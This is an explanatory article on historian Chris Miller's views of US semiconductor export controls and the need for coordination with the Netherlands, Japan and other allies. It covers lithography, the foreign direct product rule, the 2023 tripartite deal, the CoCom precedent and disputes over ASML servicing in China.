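# Chris Miller on allied coordination of chip controls with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

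## Who is Chris Miller, and why do US chip controls involve other countries?

Chris Miller is an American historian of the semiconductor industry and a prominent commentator on US export controls, the licensing rules that limit which chips and machines companies may sell to China. He is professor of international history at Tufts University's Fletcher School and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He is also a director at Greenmantle, a consultancy on economics and geopolitics, according to his Simon & Schuster author page, *Chris Miller*.

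Miller wrote three books on Russian history before turning to chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, he said he had wanted to understand why a country that launched the first satellite failed so badly at computing power. He found that a key reason was that Russia could never manufacture cutting-edge chips. His next book, "Chip War", came out on 4 October 2022 and won the Financial Times award for business book of the year. Three days after publication, the US Commerce Department announced sweeping restrictions on chip technology for China. Miller had finished the book before these rules existed, so his judgments of them come from later interviews, articles and testimony.

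Miller's case for working with allies starts from the premise that no country can produce even a moderately advanced chip on its own. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports that he said this to an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2026.

### How a chip gets made, and where

Engineers first draw the circuit with design software. A factory then builds it in layers on a thin disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer:

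1. A deposition tool lays a film of material over the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. A lithography machine projects the pattern for that layer onto the photoresist.
4. A developing machine washes part of the photoresist away, and an etching tool cuts into the film wherever it now lies bare.
5. A measuring tool checks the result, and the wafer goes round again, dozens of times for an advanced chip.

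Finally, another plant cuts the wafer into chips, then tests and packages them. In an AI processor's package, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor.

A handful of companies dominate most of these steps, and they sit in different countries.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence; Siemens | United States; Germany |
| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR | Japan |
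| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (DUV and older methods only) | Netherlands; Japan |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Measurement | KLA | United States |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix; Micron | South Korea; United States |

Some of these steps are chokepoints, which means they are controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can deny others access. EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, is the clearest case because only ASML makes the machines. But ASML also depends on others. It builds the light source in San Diego, at a US company it bought in 2013, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors.

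US policy helped spread the industry out. Miller told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* in December 2022 that as early as the 1950s, American policymakers had embraced the idea of assembling US-designed electronics in Asia. They hoped the resulting growth would bind Asian allies to the United States. Leaders from Singapore to Taipei wanted the jobs and thought that a place in American supply chains would make Washington more likely to defend them in a crisis.

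That history fits Asia better than the Netherlands, where ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the Dutch electronics company Philips. It also describes a bargain in which the allies gained business, whereas export controls mean giving some up.

### Why the type of lithography matters

The finest line a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics. Engineers estimate the limit like this:

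half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k covers everything else about the process, and it cannot physically fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the smallest features it can print in a single exposure are about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so standard EUV machines can print features of about 10 nanometres, even though their numerical aperture is just 0.33.

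EUV light is hard to produce because a laser has to hit a stream of tin droplets inside a machine the size of a bus, as Squatrito recounts in *Chris Miller. Chip War*, a review of Miller's book. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors.

A factory without EUV can still get below 36 nanometres by exposing the same layer more than once, which is called multi-patterning. It prints one set of lines, shifts the pattern by half the spacing, and prints a second set in the gaps. Output falls and defects rise because every extra pass needs more etching and often more deposition, and the second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its target. The factory also depends more on etching and deposition tools, which come mostly from US and Japanese companies.

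The Netherlands has restricted EUV exports since 2019, as Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) note in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, so by October 2022 the open question in lithography was immersion DUV. How much these older machines help China is still disputed. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that older equipment is helping China to narrow the gap in AI hardware. The American Enterprise Institute carries their op-ed, but they do not speak for Miller. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives more weight to China's difficulties, noting that Chinese companies still depend on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography and make serviceable AI chips inefficiently on older tools. Both claims can be true, because a government that wants some advanced chips may accept a wasteful process that no commercial chipmaker would choose.

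### Miller on why the tools are hard to copy

Miller explained the chokepoint most fully in a 2023 email interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. Smith asked whether China could get ASML's machines through third countries or build its own.

Miller put the chance of buying advanced lithography machines through third countries at close to zero. The industry makes only dozens of them a year for a handful of customers, shipping one takes several aircraft, and ASML's staff have to be on site to keep it running.

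Miller thought copying ASML's EUV tool was more feasible, though still "a monumentally challenging task". ASML took three decades to develop EUV, working closely with customers such as TSMC and Intel, and Miller granted that an imitator would have an easier time. He thought making the individual parts, including the smoothest mirrors ever produced, would be less difficult than getting hundreds of thousands of components to work together long enough to run a factory. If each component broke down once a year, he said, the tool would basically never work.

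Rough arithmetic supports his point. If a machine had 100,000 parts, each part failed once a year, and any failure stopped the machine, it would stop about every five minutes. For it to stop only once a week, the average part would have to go about 1,900 years between failures. Real machines have backups and scheduled maintenance, so the true requirement is less extreme, but stolen drawings would not provide the necessary reliability. That comes from running machines in real factories for years and fixing what breaks, which China's toolmakers have had much less chance to do at the leading edge.

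According to a more recent opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *China is not catching US in chip race anytime soon*, media reports suggest that China has obtained ASML trade secrets, but it will not be able to use them until 2030 or later. By Miller's argument, most of the work would remain even after China had a working prototype of an EUV machine. A useful measure of China's progress would be how many hours a week its machine can run on a production line.

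Miller told Noahpinion that lithography tools were probably the hardest to copy, but that China also trailed in deposition, etching and measurement, "often significantly". He expected China to remain well behind even if it had its own EUV machines and the accompanying tools within five years, because ASML and other toolmakers would have released newer models by then.

In July 2025, he appears to have estimated the gap on the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), he put Chinese toolmakers roughly ten years behind ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, five to six years behind TSMC. The digest is a machine-made summary that paraphrases him, so the numbers are best taken as approximate. A single figure for all toolmakers also leaves out differences between tools, which Miller had previously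 acknowledged. The difference between the two estimates makes sense because SMIC could buy foreign machines and so get further than it could have with Chinese tools alone. Controls on tools try to exploit this dependence on foreign machines.

### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US export control system, set out the new restrictions in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They worked on several levels at once. Sellers now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or the computers that contain them. They also needed one for certain chipmaking tools, and for anything bound for a Chinese factory that made chips past these thresholds:

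- processors with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (the figures name a generation of technology rather than a measured length);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume that requests for Chinese-owned factories should be denied. They would judge requests for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, which mattered a great deal to South Korea's memory chip companies.

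The new rules also required "US persons", a term that includes American citizens wherever they work, to get a licence before helping such factories develop or make chips. An American engineer working for a foreign toolmaker could therefore be covered even when the machine was not.

Early on, Miller told Kuo that he expected the rules to be partially effective at keeping advanced AI processors out of China and "fairly effective" at slowing China's progress in leading-edge processor manufacturing.

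### How US rules apply to goods made abroad

Normally a country controls exports from its own territory. The foreign direct product rule goes further and extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. It is really a family of rules, each of which covers a particular set of products and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the relevant part of the export regulations, sets out the ways in which a foreign product can qualify:

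- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology or software.
- Under some of the rules, it contains a component from such a plant.

The last test is very broad. Suppose a Japanese company builds an etching machine in Japan, to its own design, with a control chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American deposition tools. That one chip can be enough to bring the whole machine under US jurisdiction. The seller then has to check whether the regulations require a licence for that product, buyer and destination, because jurisdiction alone does not block the sale.

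A separate test is based on value. A foreign product bound for most destinations, including China, falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. For some chipmaking tools, the threshold is zero.

In 2020, Washington used the rule to apply US controls to any company that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Miller told Kuo that Huawei had to give up entire business units. In his view, this showed that China had few quick remedies when a leading company lost access to US chip technology.

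The October 2022 package added new versions of the rule for advanced chips and supercomputers, so the rule could cover an AI processor that TSMC made in Taiwan to an American design. But the package included no version for foreign chipmaking tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research had to stop selling restricted machines to advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could largely keep selling to them, subject to their own governments' rules. This left room for backfilling, in which a foreign company makes the sales that another country forbids its own companies to make. American companies would lose the business, and China would still get many of its tools.

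Miller told Noahpinion that the United States could not keep China from catching up technologically by acting alone. Washington could try to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to pass their own controls, which they did in 2023, or it could extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies. It took a form of the second approach in December 2024, after finding that Chinese buyers of concern were still purchasing foreign-made tools that relied on US technology. Its notice, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created two new versions of the rule for chipmaking tools.

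Yet the same notice largely exempted exports from listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The bureau reasoned that these governments belong to international export control groups and can legally restrict the tools themselves. One of the new versions also exempted other countries that adopt equivalent controls, which gives governments an ongoing incentive to copy the American rules.

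The US government has since widened the claim. In 2024, one of the two versions applied only to tools for Chinese companies it had listed. By August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had extended that version to tools for any factory in China that makes advanced processors or DRAM, whether or not the owner is listed.

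## What did Miller see in the 2023 Dutch and Japanese agreement?

When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, no allied government had agreed to do the same. US officials had tried for months to persuade them, according to The Diplomat (2023). European officials rebuked the United States for dictating export policy, and a major South Korean company called the rules "painful", wrote Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks).

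In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, give two reasons why Washington went first anyway. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying tools as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation gave them time to buy more. US officials also wanted to prove that they would not ask allies to bear losses they were unwilling to impose on American companies.

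By December 2022 Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2022) relayed. The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023. They published nothing, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details were still open. Allen and Benson attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. Their sources confirmed two parts of the deal: Japan and the Netherlands would restrict advanced lithography machines, and they would stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy.

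Miller wrote about the allies' position for Nikkei Asia in *U.S. allies are on board for China chip tech controls after all*. The words "after all" imply that their support had been in doubt. But a government could be on board and still have plenty of room to decide what to restrict.

### How the three sets of rules differed

Countries usually coordinate such restrictions through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps a common list of sensitive goods but leaves each member to decide on its own licences. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or print features of 45 nanometres or less. Feature size is calculated using the half-pitch formula given earlier with k fixed at 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres (193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35) for an immersion DUV machine. The list therefore covers EUV but not immersion DUV, although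 immersion machines can print features well below 45 nanometres with multi-patterning. Changing the list requires the consent of every member, including Russia.

Japan and the Netherlands wrote national rules. Japan's trade ministry issued its rules, which cover 23 types of tool, on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. Exports to China need individual approval, while exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023).

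The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her government's plans on 8 March 2023, and the licence requirement began on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). In her letter to parliament, she confined the new controls to technologies "in which the Netherlands has a unique and leading position". Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that she wanted any further restrictions to be multilateral.

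| | United States (October 2022) | Japan (July 2023) | Netherlands (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that need a licence | 11 advanced types, plus other tools for factories that make advanced chips | 23 types | A shorter list, mainly immersion lithography and some deposition tools |
| Do the rules name China? | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on citizens working in advanced Chinese factories | Yes | No | No |
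| Claims over goods made abroad | Yes, for some goods | No | No |

The US rules depend on which factory is buying a tool as well as on the tool itself. SMIC, for example, has a plant that makes 14-nanometre chips and others that make 28-nanometre chips. Under the October 2022 rules, an American company could sell an ordinary etching tool to a 28-nanometre plant but needed a licence, which officials would presumably refuse, to sell the same tool to the 14-nanometre plant. The Japanese and Dutch rules are lists of machines, and they do not stop an unlisted tool from going to either kind of plant.

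Japanese officials nonetheless said their rules went further than the American ones, because exporters needed licences for every region of the world, according to the NZ Herald. The requirement gave the trade ministry a wide view of where tools were going, but did not oblige it to refuse any licences.

Another gap is that allied companies can keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries, because their governments have not copied the American claim over goods made abroad, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Kilcrease still judged the alignment a political success, because three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the usual multilateral bodies, to address a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy and the goodwill Washington had built while coordinating sanctions on Russia. But she called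 the agreement "a single tactical victory", because Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American restriction.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States had already declared in October 2023 that any American content, however small, could bring advanced lithography equipment under its jurisdiction, as the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno recount in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). The main change for ASML in 2024 was that it now applied for these licences in The Hague rather than in Washington.

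### Miller's case against acting alone

In his mid-2023 interview with Noahpinion, Miller named two risks that call for international cooperation: China could disrupt access to chips from Taiwan, and its own chip industry could catch up. "Neither of these problems can be solved by the U.S. acting alone," he said.

The Dutch and Japanese rules affect only China's ability to catch up in chipmaking. If a blockade cut off TSMC's exports, factories elsewhere might replace some of the lost chips, but restrictions on ASML's sales to China would not. Miller also wanted limits on cooperation, warning that governments should not imagine they can collectively manage the chip industry, because they would do it badly.

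He did not spell out the steps behind his conclusion about catching up. His account of the industry supplies the starting point, and CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the rest:

1. China's chip factories need tools from the Netherlands and Japan as well as from the United States.
2. If only American companies have to stop selling, Dutch and Japanese companies can backfill.
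3. American companies then lose sales while China loses little.

China depends on foreign chipmaking tools. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Allen estimated that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent, by value, of the tools customers in China bought in 2023. The research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15 per cent. In lithography, Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main machines in 2019. China has since built its own immersion machines, but they were not ready for production in October 2026, according to Chiu's *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (2026).

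Backfilling is hard because no foreign substitutes existed for the 11 advanced types of tool in the October 2022 rules, according to Allen and Benson. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of these niches because developing a rival product would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market. An American withdrawal would have made entry more attractive by offering them China's orders without American competition. Once established there, they could have challenged American companies elsewhere.

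Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They show no calculation for either figure, and a year or two seems very quick for machines that would cost billions to develop. Even if it took longer, American controls alone would have hurt China at first and then less each year, so Miller's claim is more convincing about the long run than about 2023.

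Lost sales are surprisingly hard to find. Allen collected the China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for 2016 to 2024, with 2024 estimated. In every year it grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world. ASML and the two leading Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than elsewhere. This was partly because Chinese factories bought early, before further controls could arrive, and partly because older tools remained legal to sell.

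None of this refutes the argument about lost sales, because the allied deal was in place for most of the period after October 2022, and nobody can observe what Tokyo Electron would have sold if Japan had refused to join. The figures do rule out the simpler claim that export controls always shrink American toolmakers' business in China.

Allen's data also show backfilling that involves no ally. American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times the value of US tool exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, as the companies shipped more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from American soil. Such controls can therefore fail even if every foreign competitor stays out of the market.

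### Could Washington simply have compelled its allies?

The foreign direct product rule reaches so far that Washington might seem to need allies' obedience more than their agreement, and the 2023 deal already relied partly on pressure. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with US extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". Miller's remarks to Noahpinion leave open how much of the cooperation has to be voluntary.

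The same official added that Washington would rather not use those hammers because the diplomatic damage would be so great. There is a precedent in the sanctions the United States imposed on Poland and the Soviet Union after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington extended them to foreign companies while Western Europe was pursuing a pipeline project with Moscow, and European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, then Washington's closest European ally, complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend".

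Compulsion also gives foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite satellites, where restrictions of this kind contributed to a fall in the American share of the world market from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. A toolmaker whose only American part is a replaceable chip could swap it for a foreign one, but ASML could not easily replace the light source it builds in San Diego.

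Enforcement is the more immediate difficulty. Washington used the foreign direct product rule to close loopholes in tool controls, but enforcement remained limited without coordination with allies, according to a July 2026 article in Just Security. Chiu is more optimistic and argues that existing US rules offer a response when allied companies service Chinese factories. The two positions are closer than they look, because US jurisdiction can push an ally to negotiate, as it seems to have done with the Dutch government, but Dutch officials are still needed to inspect a Dutch company's shipments every week.

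### Why Miller advised against going further

Smith asked Miller whether the United States should follow up with new rounds of controls. Miller expected regular updates, since China would keep setting up shell companies, and compared the process to a game of whac-a-mole. But he was "cautious about major new expansions", at least for the time being, and gave Noahpinion three reasons:

- The existing controls would probably delay China's progress towards the most advanced chips.
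- Controls on older technology would work less well, because China could more easily replace American tools there.
- US policy was in a "sweet spot". It was probably limiting China's progress, yet China still thought its best strategy was to spend billions of dollars a year on American chips, which helped to fund American chip companies.

Miller had expected delay, but later in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. The chip was more advanced than the 14-nanometre chips that the October 2022 rules had aimed to stop, though SMIC's yield of usable chips remained well below TSMC's. Miller has never promised that controls would do much more than slow China down. In January 2024 he said that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears", a remark that Lind and Mastanduno quote.

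Later evidence gives more support to the point about older technology. Allen reports that Bernstein's 2024 review of China's self-sufficiency targets found that China would probably beat its goals for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for tools and materials. Allen concludes that the complexity of each segment predicts China's progress better than the severity of the controls does.

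The sweet spot depended on decisions in Beijing, and Miller wondered at the time whether China's leaders might press companies to buy domestic chips even when they were worse. The United States also expanded its controls. In October 2023 it added several dozen items to its list of controlled chipmaking technologies and materials and extended licence requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added 24 types of tool and restricted high-bandwidth memory. Some of this was the updating Miller had endorsed, but by the end it was also the kind of expansion he had advised against.

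None of his three reasons concerns the effect on the allies, which other people did raise. *U.S. Controls on China Chip Tech will Crack if Tightened too Far*, a 2022 essay in Nikkei Asia, warned that efforts to restrict older equipment could split a fragile alliance. Dutch and Japanese companies earn a lot from older tools, which have a weaker link to military AI, so their governments would find it harder to justify the lost sales to industry.

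Allies also watch what American companies are still allowed to do. By 2024, the NZ Herald reported, some Asian companies resented that the US chip designer Qualcomm could supply Huawei while Washington pressed their own governments for tighter rules. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States has to offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Miller's preference for restraint would lower those costs but would not distribute them more evenly.

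### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried to hold such a coalition together before. From 1949 to 1994 it worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno find that the controls kept growing, that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement caused conflict among the allies.

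CoCom's most famous breach was a case of backfilling. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling the Soviets similar equipment, so refusing would only lose it the order.

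Lind and Mastanduno think that cooperation is harder now than it was under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. The Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, while the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at the same time. In 2022 and 2023 the United States announced its rules months before the others, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime.

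However, far fewer companies can make an advanced lithography machine than could make a milling machine, so there are fewer potential defectors to watch. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that the technology is highly concentrated among the United States and its closest partners. CoCom's quarrels also did not make it useless, and they cite the economist Philip Hanson's judgment that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

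In "Chip War" Miller argued that copying Western chips kept the Soviet Union behind, because the technology had moved on by the time its engineers had reproduced a design. He applied similar reasoning to China's toolmakers in 2023. Lind and Mastanduno accept this history but doubt that the lesson applies to China, because Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to adopt anything new, while Chinese companies compete in world markets and have absorbed foreign technology well in solar panels and batteries.

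Their policy views are close to Miller's in 2023. They too want narrow controls and would not force allies to choose sides in a formal new CoCom, but they don't expect Washington to manage this. China's fusion of civilian and military industry gives officials reasons to add more technologies, each crisis brings new demands to punish Beijing, and few politicians in Washington gain by looking softer on China than their opponents. Events since 2023 have mostly matched their expectations.

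### Do chokepoints make anyone safer?

In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) questions whether using chokepoints makes countries safer at all. The October post introduces "The Chokepoint Trap", an essay he wrote with Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan for Foreign Affairs.

Their argument adapts Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which countries that arm to protect themselves can all end up less safe. A government that sees the world economy as a set of chokepoints tries to control as many as it can and to escape those that others control. Its rivals feel threatened and do the same. Each step makes sense for the country that takes it, but together the steps leave every country more exposed. Farrell and his co-authors think policymakers consider their own leverage but overlook what happens when many countries build it up at once.

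ASML is one of Farrell's examples. US pressure keeps its EUV machines out of China, China could respond by withholding rare-earth metals, and European researchers have sketched a scenario in which Washington in effect takes control of the company. This is awkward for Miller's position in particular, because allied unity might make the controls work better but also provoke a stronger Chinese reaction. To Beijing, a united coalition is more dangerous than the United States alone because it leaves China no other supplier.

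Miller does not appear to have answered Farrell publicly, but what he told Noahpinion in 2023 partly answers him. Miller said that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders had been calling for less dependence on the United States since at least 2014, so anyone who blames the export controls for that goal has the chronology backwards. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap, which Allen describes, supports Miller's point. It called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030.

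Yet Allen also reports a case that fits Farrell's theory almost perfectly. In 2018 the United States cut off chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The following year the memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC itself, but it feared what might come. Allen replies that a company can want to replace foreign tools without being able to. Chinese toolmakers' research spending was growing very fast before the 2022 controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021.

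That reply addresses China's progress more than the danger of retaliation. Nordot reported that as Japan's rules took effect in July 2023, China was about to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals needed for chip production, in apparent retaliation for the US controls. China supplies most of the world's stock of both metals, and an agreement among toolmaking countries does not give them another source.

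## Why do Washington and its allies disagree over selling and servicing tools in China?

China spent far more on foreign chipmaking tools after the export controls began than before. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, obtained sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Chinese customers paid these five companies $38 billion in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and made up 39 per cent of the companies' worldwide revenue. The figures are for each company's financial year and include services as well as machines.

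The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect in 2023 but did not stop the growth. Some of that growth was stockpiling. In an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres argue that Chinese chipmakers had about two years to buy tools in advance, because the Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion DUV and measurement tools until September 2024.

American lawmakers think the burden is divided unfairly. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies while Washington was tightening the rules for American toolmakers. Only part of that increase can be backfilling, in which foreign companies take orders that American companies can no longer fill. No American company makes lithography machines, so ASML takes no order from Applied Materials when it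 sells one to SMIC. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies, so its sales would be better evidence of backfilling.

American companies also kept some of this business. The committee found that Lam Research may have moved sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer stand-ins that Washington had not yet listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security also granted licences for sales to SMIC after listing it in 2020.

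### What could the machines sold in 2024 produce?

Most of the argument concerns ASML's immersion DUV machines, which can make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times. China took 70 per cent of ASML's sales of these machines in 2024, according to AEI, which then estimated what they could do:

1. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide that year. Seventy per cent of them is about 90.
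2. Most were of a type that exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The report puts the ceiling at 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, which is the lower speed kept up every hour of the year.
3. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a factory has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones.

The report concludes that these machines could support "several million" wafers a year of roughly 7-nanometre chips, which seems high. Ninety machines running at the ceiling make 216 million exposures a year. Repeating a dozen layers turns 80 steps into 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, which gives 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers if the immersion machines print every layer. To get well above that, factories would have to print the less critical layers on older machines, as is common, but also run the immersion machines without ever stopping for repairs, which is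 impossible.

But Huawei needs much less than this. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and only one in five works, the lowest yield AEI mentions for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, about a twentieth of the lower total. The machines would still be sufficient if this estimate were several times too low.

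Not all of these machines would be available, since memory makers and factories producing ordinary chips also use them. China also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and the same report says the country has only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Lithography machines therefore probably do not limit Huawei in the short run. China already has several hundred DUV machines that can do this work, so a ban on new sales would mostly affect output in later years. To reduce output sooner, Washington would have to address the machines already in China.

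### Why servicing matters

Both versions of the MATCH Act, a bill that Congress took up in April 2026, define servicing broadly. The definition covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and adjustments to the production process, whether engineers do the work in person or remotely.

An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, according to AEI, and ASML often does it on site. Without this work, parts would wear out and the machine would gradually lose its alignment. Multi-patterning would probably suffer first, because it depends most on precise alignment. A factory could still make simple chips on a machine that no longer produced enough working advanced ones.

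How fast this would happen is less clear, and the report offers no estimate. Chinese factories could strip some machines for parts, train their own technicians and buy components through intermediaries. Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools to make 7-nanometre chips with older ASML equipment. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce output unevenly over months and years.

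In 2023, Miller thought China had almost no chance of buying advanced lithography machines through third countries, partly because the machines need ASML's staff on site. In June 2026, press reports said that US officials suspected an EUV machine had reached China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that ASML has never shipped one there. If the suspicion is right, somebody else moved the machine, and Miller was too confident about how easily governments could track these sales. His point about upkeep would still hold, because a lone EUV machine without ASML's engineers and parts would be more useful for taking apart than for making chips.

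Washington began pressing its allies to limit servicing in 2024, under President Biden, and the Trump administration took up the request in early 2025. Late in Biden's term, the Dutch economy minister, Dirk Beljaarts, said on a visit to Washington to promote trade that ASML must be allowed to "do business as freely as possible" (Psaledakis and Sterling, *On US visit, Dutch politician talks importance of ASML, China trade*). He had no authority over export controls, but his remark shows how much the two governments disagreed.

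In its 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP went beyond servicing and called for countrywide controls, which restrict sales to anyone in China. The controls would cover every tool that handles standard 300-millimetre wafers and all other chokepoint tools. The committee said Washington should use the foreign direct product rule if the allies did not go along.

### Why the allies resist

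The obvious reason is money. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. But ASML could survive the loss. It had already told investors to expect China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, a figure that the Dutch MP Hoogeveen cited in parliamentary questions, and some of the toolmakers acknowledged to the House committee that they do not need China for long-term growth.

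The legal objection is more difficult. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, tells Hoogeveen that Dutch policy rests on the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. As a result, he says, controls do not single out a country, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban. A US-style rule that names China and presumes refusal conflicts with all three principles. Japan's 2023 rules also avoid naming China.

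Yet the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 within this framework, because officials can refuse each sale they judge to be a security risk. European law makes it hard to announce a ban on China, but the Netherlands has one in practice for EUV machines. To block ordinary immersion machines or repair visits in the same way, the Dutch government would have to be persuaded that they carry a comparable risk. Sjoerdsma calls his government's approach "surgical", which suggests that it is not persuaded they do.

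A servicing ban could also conflict with ASML's contracts to maintain machines it has already sold. Hoogeveen asked whether a ban would force the company to breach those contracts. Sjoerdsma replied only that companies might no longer be able to service delivered machines without a licence, and that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and exceptions.

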